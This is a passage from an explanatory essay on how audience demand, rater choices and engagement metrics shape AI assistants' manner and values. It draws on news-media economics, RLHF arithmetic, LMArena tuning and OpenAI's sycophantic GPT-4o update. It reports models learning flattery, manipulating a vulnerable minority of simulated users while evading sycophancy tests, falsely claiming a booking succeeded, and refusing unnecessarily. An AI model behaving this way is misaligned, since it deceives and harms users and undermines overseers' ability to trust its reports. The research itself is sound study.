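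Placing Fox one standard deviation earlier in the channel lineup led people to watch it for about 2.5 more minutes a week, and raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among those who watched more as a result. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers prefer channels close to their own views and also move toward the views of the channels they watch. In a ten-year simulation, a standard index of polarisation rose by about 2.5%, and the public began to split into two camps. When they removed the preference for like-minded channels, the public did not split. The simulated rise was similar to the rise in survey data, but the surveys are too noisy to establish that polarisation rose at all.

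This feedback loop could mislead anyone who measures demand by comparing a product with its current users. If a television channel had persuaded its viewers to share its views, it would look as if the channel had chosen its slant to match what they already believed.

MSNBC plausibly did follow audience demand. It had no obvious slant for its first ten years, then moved left from about 2006 as a business strategy. Fox News fits a simple account of demand less well. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that it was far to the right of the position that would have maximized its viewing. They estimate that it could have raised weekly viewing from about 60 minutes per viewer to about 95 by moving to the centre in 2008, if its rivals had kept their positions.

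Martin and Yurukoglu do not conclude that Fox's owners sacrificed profit for influence, because audience size is a poor guide to the channel's profit. In 2015 Fox received 64% of its revenue from fees paid by cable and satellite companies, which may pay more for a channel unlike the others. Advertisers may also value some viewers more than others. Audience size is an equally poor guide to profit for an AI company that gets most of its money from a minority of its users.

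### What readers choose when they can see the bias

None of these studies can show whether people choose like-minded news because they enjoy agreement or because they think such news is more accurate. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, designed experiments in which the two motives would lead to different choices. They recruited about 5,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020 and told them about an official report with one finding that each party would like. In the first experiment, the report estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs.

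The Boston Herald had published one article that mentioned both findings and another that mentioned only the one about jobs. Chopra and colleagues told half the participants about the first article and half about the second, then offered everyone a free newsletter of the Herald's articles. In the second experiment, they did the same with a Republican health plan and an article that left out the finding Republicans liked. The table shows how sign-ups differed between participants told about the article that omitted a finding and those told about the balanced one.

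| Participants | Herald left out the finding Democrats liked | Herald left out the finding Republicans liked |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | down 8.6 points | down 2.6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Trump voters | up 0.5 points (not statistically significant) | down 5.2 points |

The larger drops are substantial, because only 18% to 19% of those groups signed up after hearing about balanced coverage. People who cared only about accuracy should have avoided both kinds of bias, since both groups saw that the selective newsletter was less accurate even when it favoured their side. People who cared only about agreement should have signed up more often when the bias favoured their side. Neither group clearly did. Chopra and colleagues conclude that both motives matter and estimate that they are about equally strong.

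Chopra and colleagues told participants the report's main findings before telling them what the Herald had left out. Ordinary readers rarely have this information, and neither do people who ask an assistant to summarise something they haven't read. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to omissions they know about. People's desire for accuracy may do much less to discourage omissions they can't see.

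People's preference for news they agree with also looks weaker when they browse. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked what people read on an experimental news site. Of every 100 articles the average partisan user opened, 36 came from politically sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones, even when the source was shown. Opening an article is a much smaller commitment than subscribing, so these figures may understate how much people prefer sympathetic sources when they choose a regular one.

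People can also come to trust a like-minded source too much even if they don't care whether it agrees with them. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) show how this can happen with a theoretical model in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People in the model never learn the truth directly, so they judge a source by how well it matches their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased.

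Suppose a reader's hunches have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with the conservative position, which is itself unrelated to the truth. A neutral source whose reports have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth will have a correlation of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 with her hunches. A conservative source whose reports have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.5 with the conservative position will have a correlation of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 with her hunches, so she concludes that the less accurate source is the better one. Her tiny bias matters because her hunches are so poor that small differences in agreement look like large differences in quality. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang also find that consulting a wider range of sources may not help, because she judges all of them by the same hunches.

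### Which designs would work for AI assistants

The effect of demand is easiest to identify when audiences differ but the owner is the same, as with two newspapers in one chain. AI companies offer few such comparisons because they sell much the same assistant everywhere. Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, USA Today and The Christian Science Monitor from their analysis because these papers had no local market whose politics they could follow. A general-purpose assistant has no such market either. If its answers suit the average customer, researchers cannot tell from that single product whether the company aimed at that customer or its staff share the customer's views.

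Researchers could still copy part of the newspaper study. They can score assistants' answers by the phrases they use, and with usage figures by area they could test whether Republican areas favour right-leaning assistants. But they would have only about half a dozen major assistants to compare, rather than 290 newspapers, and the assistants differ in much more than slant. Copilot comes with office software, for example, so its popularity in an area may depend more on local jobs than on local politics. Even a clear result would show only that users prefer assistants that agree with them, not that companies cater to that preference.

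To show that consumer demand shapes the values AI models express, researchers would need to compare the answers one company's models give to different audiences. They could compare countries, but differences in training text between languages and in rules between governments could also affect the answers. Choosing countries that share a language would reduce this problem. Researchers could also compare answers over time, as an assistant's audience spreads from enthusiasts to the general public, but the company will usually have replaced the model several times in that period.

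The Sinclair design suits sudden changes in company policy, such as the overnight change to Grok's answer about threats to civilisation. Researchers could compare Grok's usage before and after the change with that of its rivals. A changed system prompt is better for this than a new model, which usually also brings new abilities. But when a company changes the product for everyone at once, no city keeps the old version, so rivals are the only comparison left. Users who left Grok for ChatGPT would count twice, once as Grok's loss and once as ChatGPT's gain, making the effect look larger than it was.

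Researchers could use employers' software contracts the way studies of television use channel numbers. Many people use the assistant their employer bought, which the employer often chose for reasons unrelated to politics. If staff at otherwise similar firms drifted toward the views of the assistant they were given, a match between an assistant's views and its users' views would be weak evidence that the company had shaped the assistant to suit them.

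The newsletter experiment would be the easiest to repeat, since it needs no data from the company. Researchers could tell people truthfully what an assistant had left out of an answer and then offer them a month's access to the assistant.

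## How people's ratings become a model's behaviour

An AI developer can train its model directly on people's choices, whereas a newspaper learns what readers like mainly from its sales and can respond only by getting its staff to write differently. But the people whose choices train the model are often not the developer's customers.

### From one choice to a changed model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard formula for learning from comparisons. A fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a person picks one. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at

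P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, an assistant that chased the score alone could drift into text that the reward model has never seen and judges badly, or give one high-scoring answer over and over. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the assistant has moved from the starting model. The best compromise between score and penalty has an exact solution:

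new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the question add up to 1. The smaller β is, the harder training pushes the assistant toward high scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that training directly on the pairs, without a reward model, has the same ideal result.

Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, and the starting model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model agrees about 88% of the time.

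With β at 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. Any smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference, and at 0.05 the model would agree 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured an exaggeration in the same direction when they trained small models on the views of a majority. The result also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. With β at 0.1, a model that initially agreed 5% of the time would rise to 28%, and one that never agreed would stay at zero.

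The example has only two answers, which differ only in whether they agree. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and clarity, and the score combines all of these. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured the combined effect using publicly available reward models trained on people's preferences. They took factual questions on which a user had pushed for a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, when the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the user's error rose with the number of answers generated. On the rest, it fell.

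The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approaches, because it assumes unlimited comparisons and a training run that reaches the best compromise. In practice, a reward model learns from limited data and makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pushes strongly toward high scores, a few answers that agree with the user and have extremely high scores can dominate, even if answers that correct the user score better on average.

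A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user only from pairs of answers in which one agrees more than the other. *Value Drifts* found that in widely used preference data, the two answers in a pair seldom express very different values.

The 55% could describe two different groups of raters. Every rater might slightly prefer agreement, or 55% of them might always prefer it and the rest never. The reward gap is 0.20 in both cases, and every user gets the model that agrees 88% of the time.

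### Whose taste the ratings record

Paid workers produce many of the ratings, following the developer's written instructions. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then reduced their feedback to a single score (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). A worker who enjoys flattery but is told to reward honesty should mark flattery down. Developers also choose which conversations the workers see. These ratings mix the workers' own tastes with the developer's wishes, so a trait they produce may have a supply-side cause.

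Volunteers on public comparison sites are closer to consumers. They ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer, without rating guidelines. But they are not choosing a product to buy or use long term, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may have unusual tastes. Developers also get live feedback from their own customers when users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down inside an assistant.

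Some raters are AI models. For Claude 2, released in 2023, Anthropic trained its reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. An AI grader applies principles written by the developer, so consumers have no part in its ratings unless the grader was trained on people's choices.

The kind of rater makes a measurable difference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human choices at Meta. The researchers had an AI model rate each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and separately judge whether the claim was valid. The last column below shows the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

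| Data | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers on a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
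| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a project on diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding the remaining pairs, in which both answers were equally agreeable, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic. Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and raters were rewarding answers that said so. The volunteers' choices are more worrying, because the volunteers favoured agreeable answers by a wide margin even when the user's moral claim was invalid. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

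One possible reason is that the volunteers were judging replies to their own opinions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling" (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). Shapira and colleagues conjecture the same, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. The difference between the datasets is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the questions, models and instructions also differed.

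### What raters reward

The best-known early attempt to work out which features of an answer people prefer is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They used these labels to predict which answer the crowdworker had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

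With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped, so a model trained on the raters' choices would have mixed incentives whenever a user was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also favoured explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

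Those raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so vanity is a poor explanation for their mistakes. They could not look anything up, so they resemble the readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, who want the truth but cannot tell who is offering it. The test was also hard, because the researchers had picked each endorsement of a misconception as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

Some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained on the reward model through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured became less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its pretraining text or example answers must have contributed.

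### Raters who want different things

A single reward model works best if people broadly agree about what makes a good answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested how much they agree. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. Many of the conversations were about personal values or topics that divide the participant's community.

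The models' ranking depended on who was rating and what they were discussing. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Claude 2 did better when participants could talk about anything they liked than when they discussed controversial topics. In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw up to four answers. When the researchers let only one group, such as men or white people, choose the model, people outside that group tended to get one they liked less.

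Before talking to any model, participants had also scored how important various qualities were. Being factual, fluent and helpful averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Fitting the participant's own values averaged 54, and scores varied widely. If these people are typical, many customers would not choose an assistant for its values.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later sorted the 1,500 replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness, at 49%, was the only value that more than a quarter of people asked for. Some meant expert consensus with sources, some meant every side of an argument, and some meant facts that "political correctness" might suppress. About 18% objected to a model that was biased or tried to influence them.

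Of the people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. If raters with a clear view split in the same proportions whenever one answer sounded more human than the other, then with β at 0.1, a model that sounded human half the time would end up doing so more than 99% of the time. The third who disliked it would rarely get the answers they preferred. Many participants also attached conditions, such as wanting a model never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", which a choice between two answers cannot record.

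These replies are brief and come from English-speaking online workers. Two people who sorted the same replies agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The workers may also have left out qualities they took for granted.

People can ask for one thing in a model and reward another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had picked the answer with the most errors. PRISM participants often asked for a model that admits uncertainty, but Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that voters on a public comparison site strongly disliked tentative answers. The voters were different people, and tentative answers may be worse in other ways, but a developer who trained on such votes would probably get a more confident model than the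 one PRISM participants asked for.

### Public rankings as a sales target

Caoui's data came from LMArena, the best-known comparison site, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, votes for one, and then learns which models they were. The site combines the votes using the same logistic formula as a reward model, but gives each model a single score for all its answers. Journalists and the industry follow the ranking closely, so a high place is good publicity. This gives a developer a reason to please the voters even if they are nothing like its customers.

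In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download, and announced a high LMArena score for one of them, Maverick. The version on LMArena ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but it was not the version that people could download. LMArena said Meta had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which this version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The unmodified Maverick ranked below rivals that were months old when LMArena added it, according to Neowin.

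Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental" and that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have been clearer. The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model's manner to voters' tastes, and that doing so can raise the model's ranking. But the ranking is limited evidence of demand, since Meta offered the public a plainer model than the one voters liked.

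Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies commonly tested versions in private, including 27 Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck as well as quality. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

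Large companies also received more of the votes and questions, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models that were free to download shared 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models and felt that the site showed them too rarely. Their experiment still supports the idea that a developer with enough of the voters' data can train a model to please those voters.

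LMArena had already tried to separate style from substance in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula, so that the chance of A beating B became the logistic function of

r(A) − r(B) + γz

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, and γ is how much voters reward that relative difference. If one answer is 20 words longer, z is 0.33 when the shorter answer has 20 words, but only 0.02 when it has 500. The correction also covered headings, bold type and lists, though length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

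In 2025 the site, now called Arena, extended the correction to emojis and tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 and Meta's experimental Maverick dropped after the change, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. In its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the data company Scale AI describes its own rival ranking, which corrects for answers' length, formatting and loading time.

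These corrections can go too far. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and a correction that treats the whole effect of length as style would then penalise a real improvement. Customers also want some of what the corrections remove. Caoui estimated how much more valuable the available models became to users between 2024 and 2025, and attributed 61% of the gain for the average user to greater intelligence. Most of the rest came from features such as tone, readability and formatting, which mattered more for practical advice than for coding. Voters' tastes also differed mainly over style. The site's votes are therefore better evidence of demand for a tone than for a moral or political outlook, especially as many of its questions are about coding and other tasks.

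### Fewer human judgements, more automatic ones

Developers now get much of their reward signal from programs that check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs, and people's tastes play no part in those scores. Moral questions, advice and conversation have no such check. Lambert, who writes about how companies train models, argued in 2025 that training on human preferences remained central for this reason, even as reasoning attracted more attention. OpenAI has said that it combines reward signals from various sources. Companies publish too little about the mixture for outsiders to work out how much customers' tastes affect the reward.

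Where developers still use human judgement, it often shapes the assistant indirectly. LMArena wrote in 2024 that developers train most models with an AI judge or a reward model in place of people. Human choices shape or test the judge, which scores the assistant's answers. LMArena has also run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, so developers can see how the public votes before deciding what to launch.

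An AI judge can favour agreement even if no rater or customer has asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge prefer sycophantic answers. The 20 included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which a developer might well put in its principles. They wrote pairs of grading guides, one emphasising a value and one suppressing it, and used them to train a small model. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained with guides that emphasised the values than with guides that suppressed them.

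This effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values because they expected an effect. Randomly chosen values moved the model in either direction. But the result means a developer could make an assistant more sycophantic by instructing its grader to be kind. The assistant would seem to have learned to please its customers, although the cause would be the developer's instruction rather than customer demand.

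## Live user feedback and the pressure to keep users coming back

Paid raters and volunteers on comparison sites only stand in for customers. Once a company releases an assistant, it can learn from the customers themselves, in far larger numbers and at little cost.

### How use of one version shapes the next

Users give some feedback deliberately, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, reacting to an answer with an emoji, or choosing between two answers shown side by side. Other feedback comes from how they use the assistant, such as whether they send another message or come back the next day. The share of users who come back within a day or a week is called the return rate.

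A company can train on user feedback, usually through a reward model. It can also use the feedback to choose between finished versions. In an A/B test, it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares their ratings and return rates. If users come back more often to a version that happens to flatter them more, releasing that version makes the product more flattering, even if the company never trained on customer ratings.

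According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, OpenAI researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), an earlier Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey quoted on ziyunli's personal website, reports that early versions trained heavily on these choices did not score much better on internal tests of skills such as science and reasoning. Users probably liked them for something else, such as their manner. Some staff warned that relying too much on this feedback could make the model unsafe.

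### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published unusually detailed measurements of how live feedback changes a model. People can attach a heart emoji to the Meta AI chatbot's answers, and do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested all three on the public.

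| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | up 9.7% | down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | up 28% | down 16% | 2.8% |

People often react to a friendly farewell with a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to people who were still talking. Customers had rewarded farewells without wanting more of them. A behavior can therefore have a demand-side cause even if customers dislike it.

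The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The effect was small in absolute terms, since a 28% increase means about 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. But the reward model tended to lower the scores of justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

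They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A new user whose share of hearted answers was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning hearts brings people back.

### The GPT-4o update

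In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that tracking usage had been controversial inside the company when it began in early 2023. By April 2025 the rates at which users returned daily and weekly were important measures of success.

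Engineers made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test that followed. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

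Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the team could counter the good results from users only with its own judgement. OpenAI says it released HH because of those results, and it finished the rollout on Friday 25 April.

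Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later said that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April.

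That version, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Customers who wanted those abilities therefore got a flattering model as well.

Customers' ratings and return visits favoured HH, but their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it in three days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. The test may also have been too short, since OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Another possible reason is that testers received their compliments in private, while the public could see that ChatGPT was flattering everyone. Screenshots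 on social media could have led users to discount the compliments, just as readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news discount a source's agreement once they know why it agrees.

User feedback may not have been the only cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". If the claim is right, OpenAI's staff had instructed the model to do some of the mirroring.

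### How one extra signal can reverse the result

A little arithmetic shows how adding a signal could undo a company's protection against flattery. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. (These numbers are invented.) If feedback has a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

−0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8w − 0.3

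This is negative when w is below 37.5% and positive when it is above. The formula that turns rewards into behaviour then magnifies the difference. If β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, a model that began by flattering half the time would end up flattering 35% of the time if feedback had 30% of the weight, and 65% of the time if it had 45%. This shift can happen without anyone's tastes changing or anyone at the company wanting more flattery.

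The same arithmetic shows how changes that look safe one at a time can be harmful together. If feedback starts with 20% of the weight and two changes each add 10 percentage points, either change alone raises its weight to 30%, where training still discourages flattery. Both together raise it to 40%, where training encourages flattery.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. By then the Times had begun to uncover cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and it eventually found nearly 50. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. The company brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along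 with other legacy models*.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. By the end of November, customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

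The memo is strong evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing customers over its model's manner, though OpenAI could also meet a usage target by making the product faster or more accurate. In December Altman went further and declared a "code red", the highest of the company's three levels of urgency, according to Quartz. His December memo called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had blamed such signals for the failed update.

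OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the people who had asked for its return had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they objected partly to the new model's colder personality.

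The 0.1% figure understates how many people might have wanted a model like GPT-4o, because only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it again for every new chat. Retiring it disappointed some of OpenAI's most attached customers, but this is weak evidence that the company put principle ahead of profit. A judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, so keeping the model could have been expensive.

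OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record several changes to ChatGPT's manner. In January, OpenAI reduced its reasoning model's thinking time because users preferred faster answers, and made another model's default personality more conversational. In February it made the tone "more measured and grounded". In early March it cut needless caveats, citing user feedback, and two weeks later it cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers invite another message, so removing them could have reduced use, but they may also have been annoying customers. None of these notes mentions a change in the model's political views.

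### Whether returning shows that an assistant is useful

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI denies trying to hook people and says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It tracks whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", but says that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also says it has changed how it uses feedback, and it has introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

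Trying to maximize the time users spend is different from trying to maximize how often they return. A company that wanted only time would have a reason to drag conversations out, while people return to a good calculator because it is quick. But users also returned more often to HH, so a company cannot tell from the return rate whether an assistant is useful or flattering.

An average can also hide a large change in a few people. Suppose a new version makes no difference to 98% of users, but the other 2% become dependent on it and go from using it on 40% of days to 90%. The average rises by one percentage point, and the A/B test counts as a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because people who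 are already struggling use it more, but either way, a company that treats their visits as a sign of usefulness will misread them.

Meta has been more open about wanting engagement, at least for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

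From the first version of the characters to the last, the share of answers with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Unnecessary refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. A preachy answer passes moral judgement on the user, so these changes are some of the best evidence that the pursuit of engagement can change the values a model expresses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta also tracked preachiness and refusals as faults, and its staff might have reduced them even if they weren't pursuing engagement.

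A reward model trained on user conversations to predict users' preferences rated one version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but real users engaged with that version slightly less deeply. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting errors in the reward model.

Users' behaviour also influenced the example answers that new versions learned to imitate. Meta generated several answers to real users' messages and selected examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of a small open model, SmolLM3. On open-ended questions, the model validated the user 81% of the time after learning from example answers and 76% after the preference training that followed, so preference training did not create the habit in that model.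 In a product like Meta's, however, the example answers may already reflect users' tastes.

### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. AI models played the users because researchers could not ethically let a chatbot learn to exploit vulnerable people. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to answers that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to give in. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

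The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while it still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change.

Protections worked poorly. Harmful behaviour remained common even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings but backfired in one where the assistant was supposed to book tickets and the booking tool failed. There, the assistant learned to talk people out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

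Because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, the experiment cannot tell us how many real users behave this way. But it shows that a model can learn in training to identify such users even when a company has few of them. An A/B test that reports only averages could easily miss the harm or count it as a small improvement.

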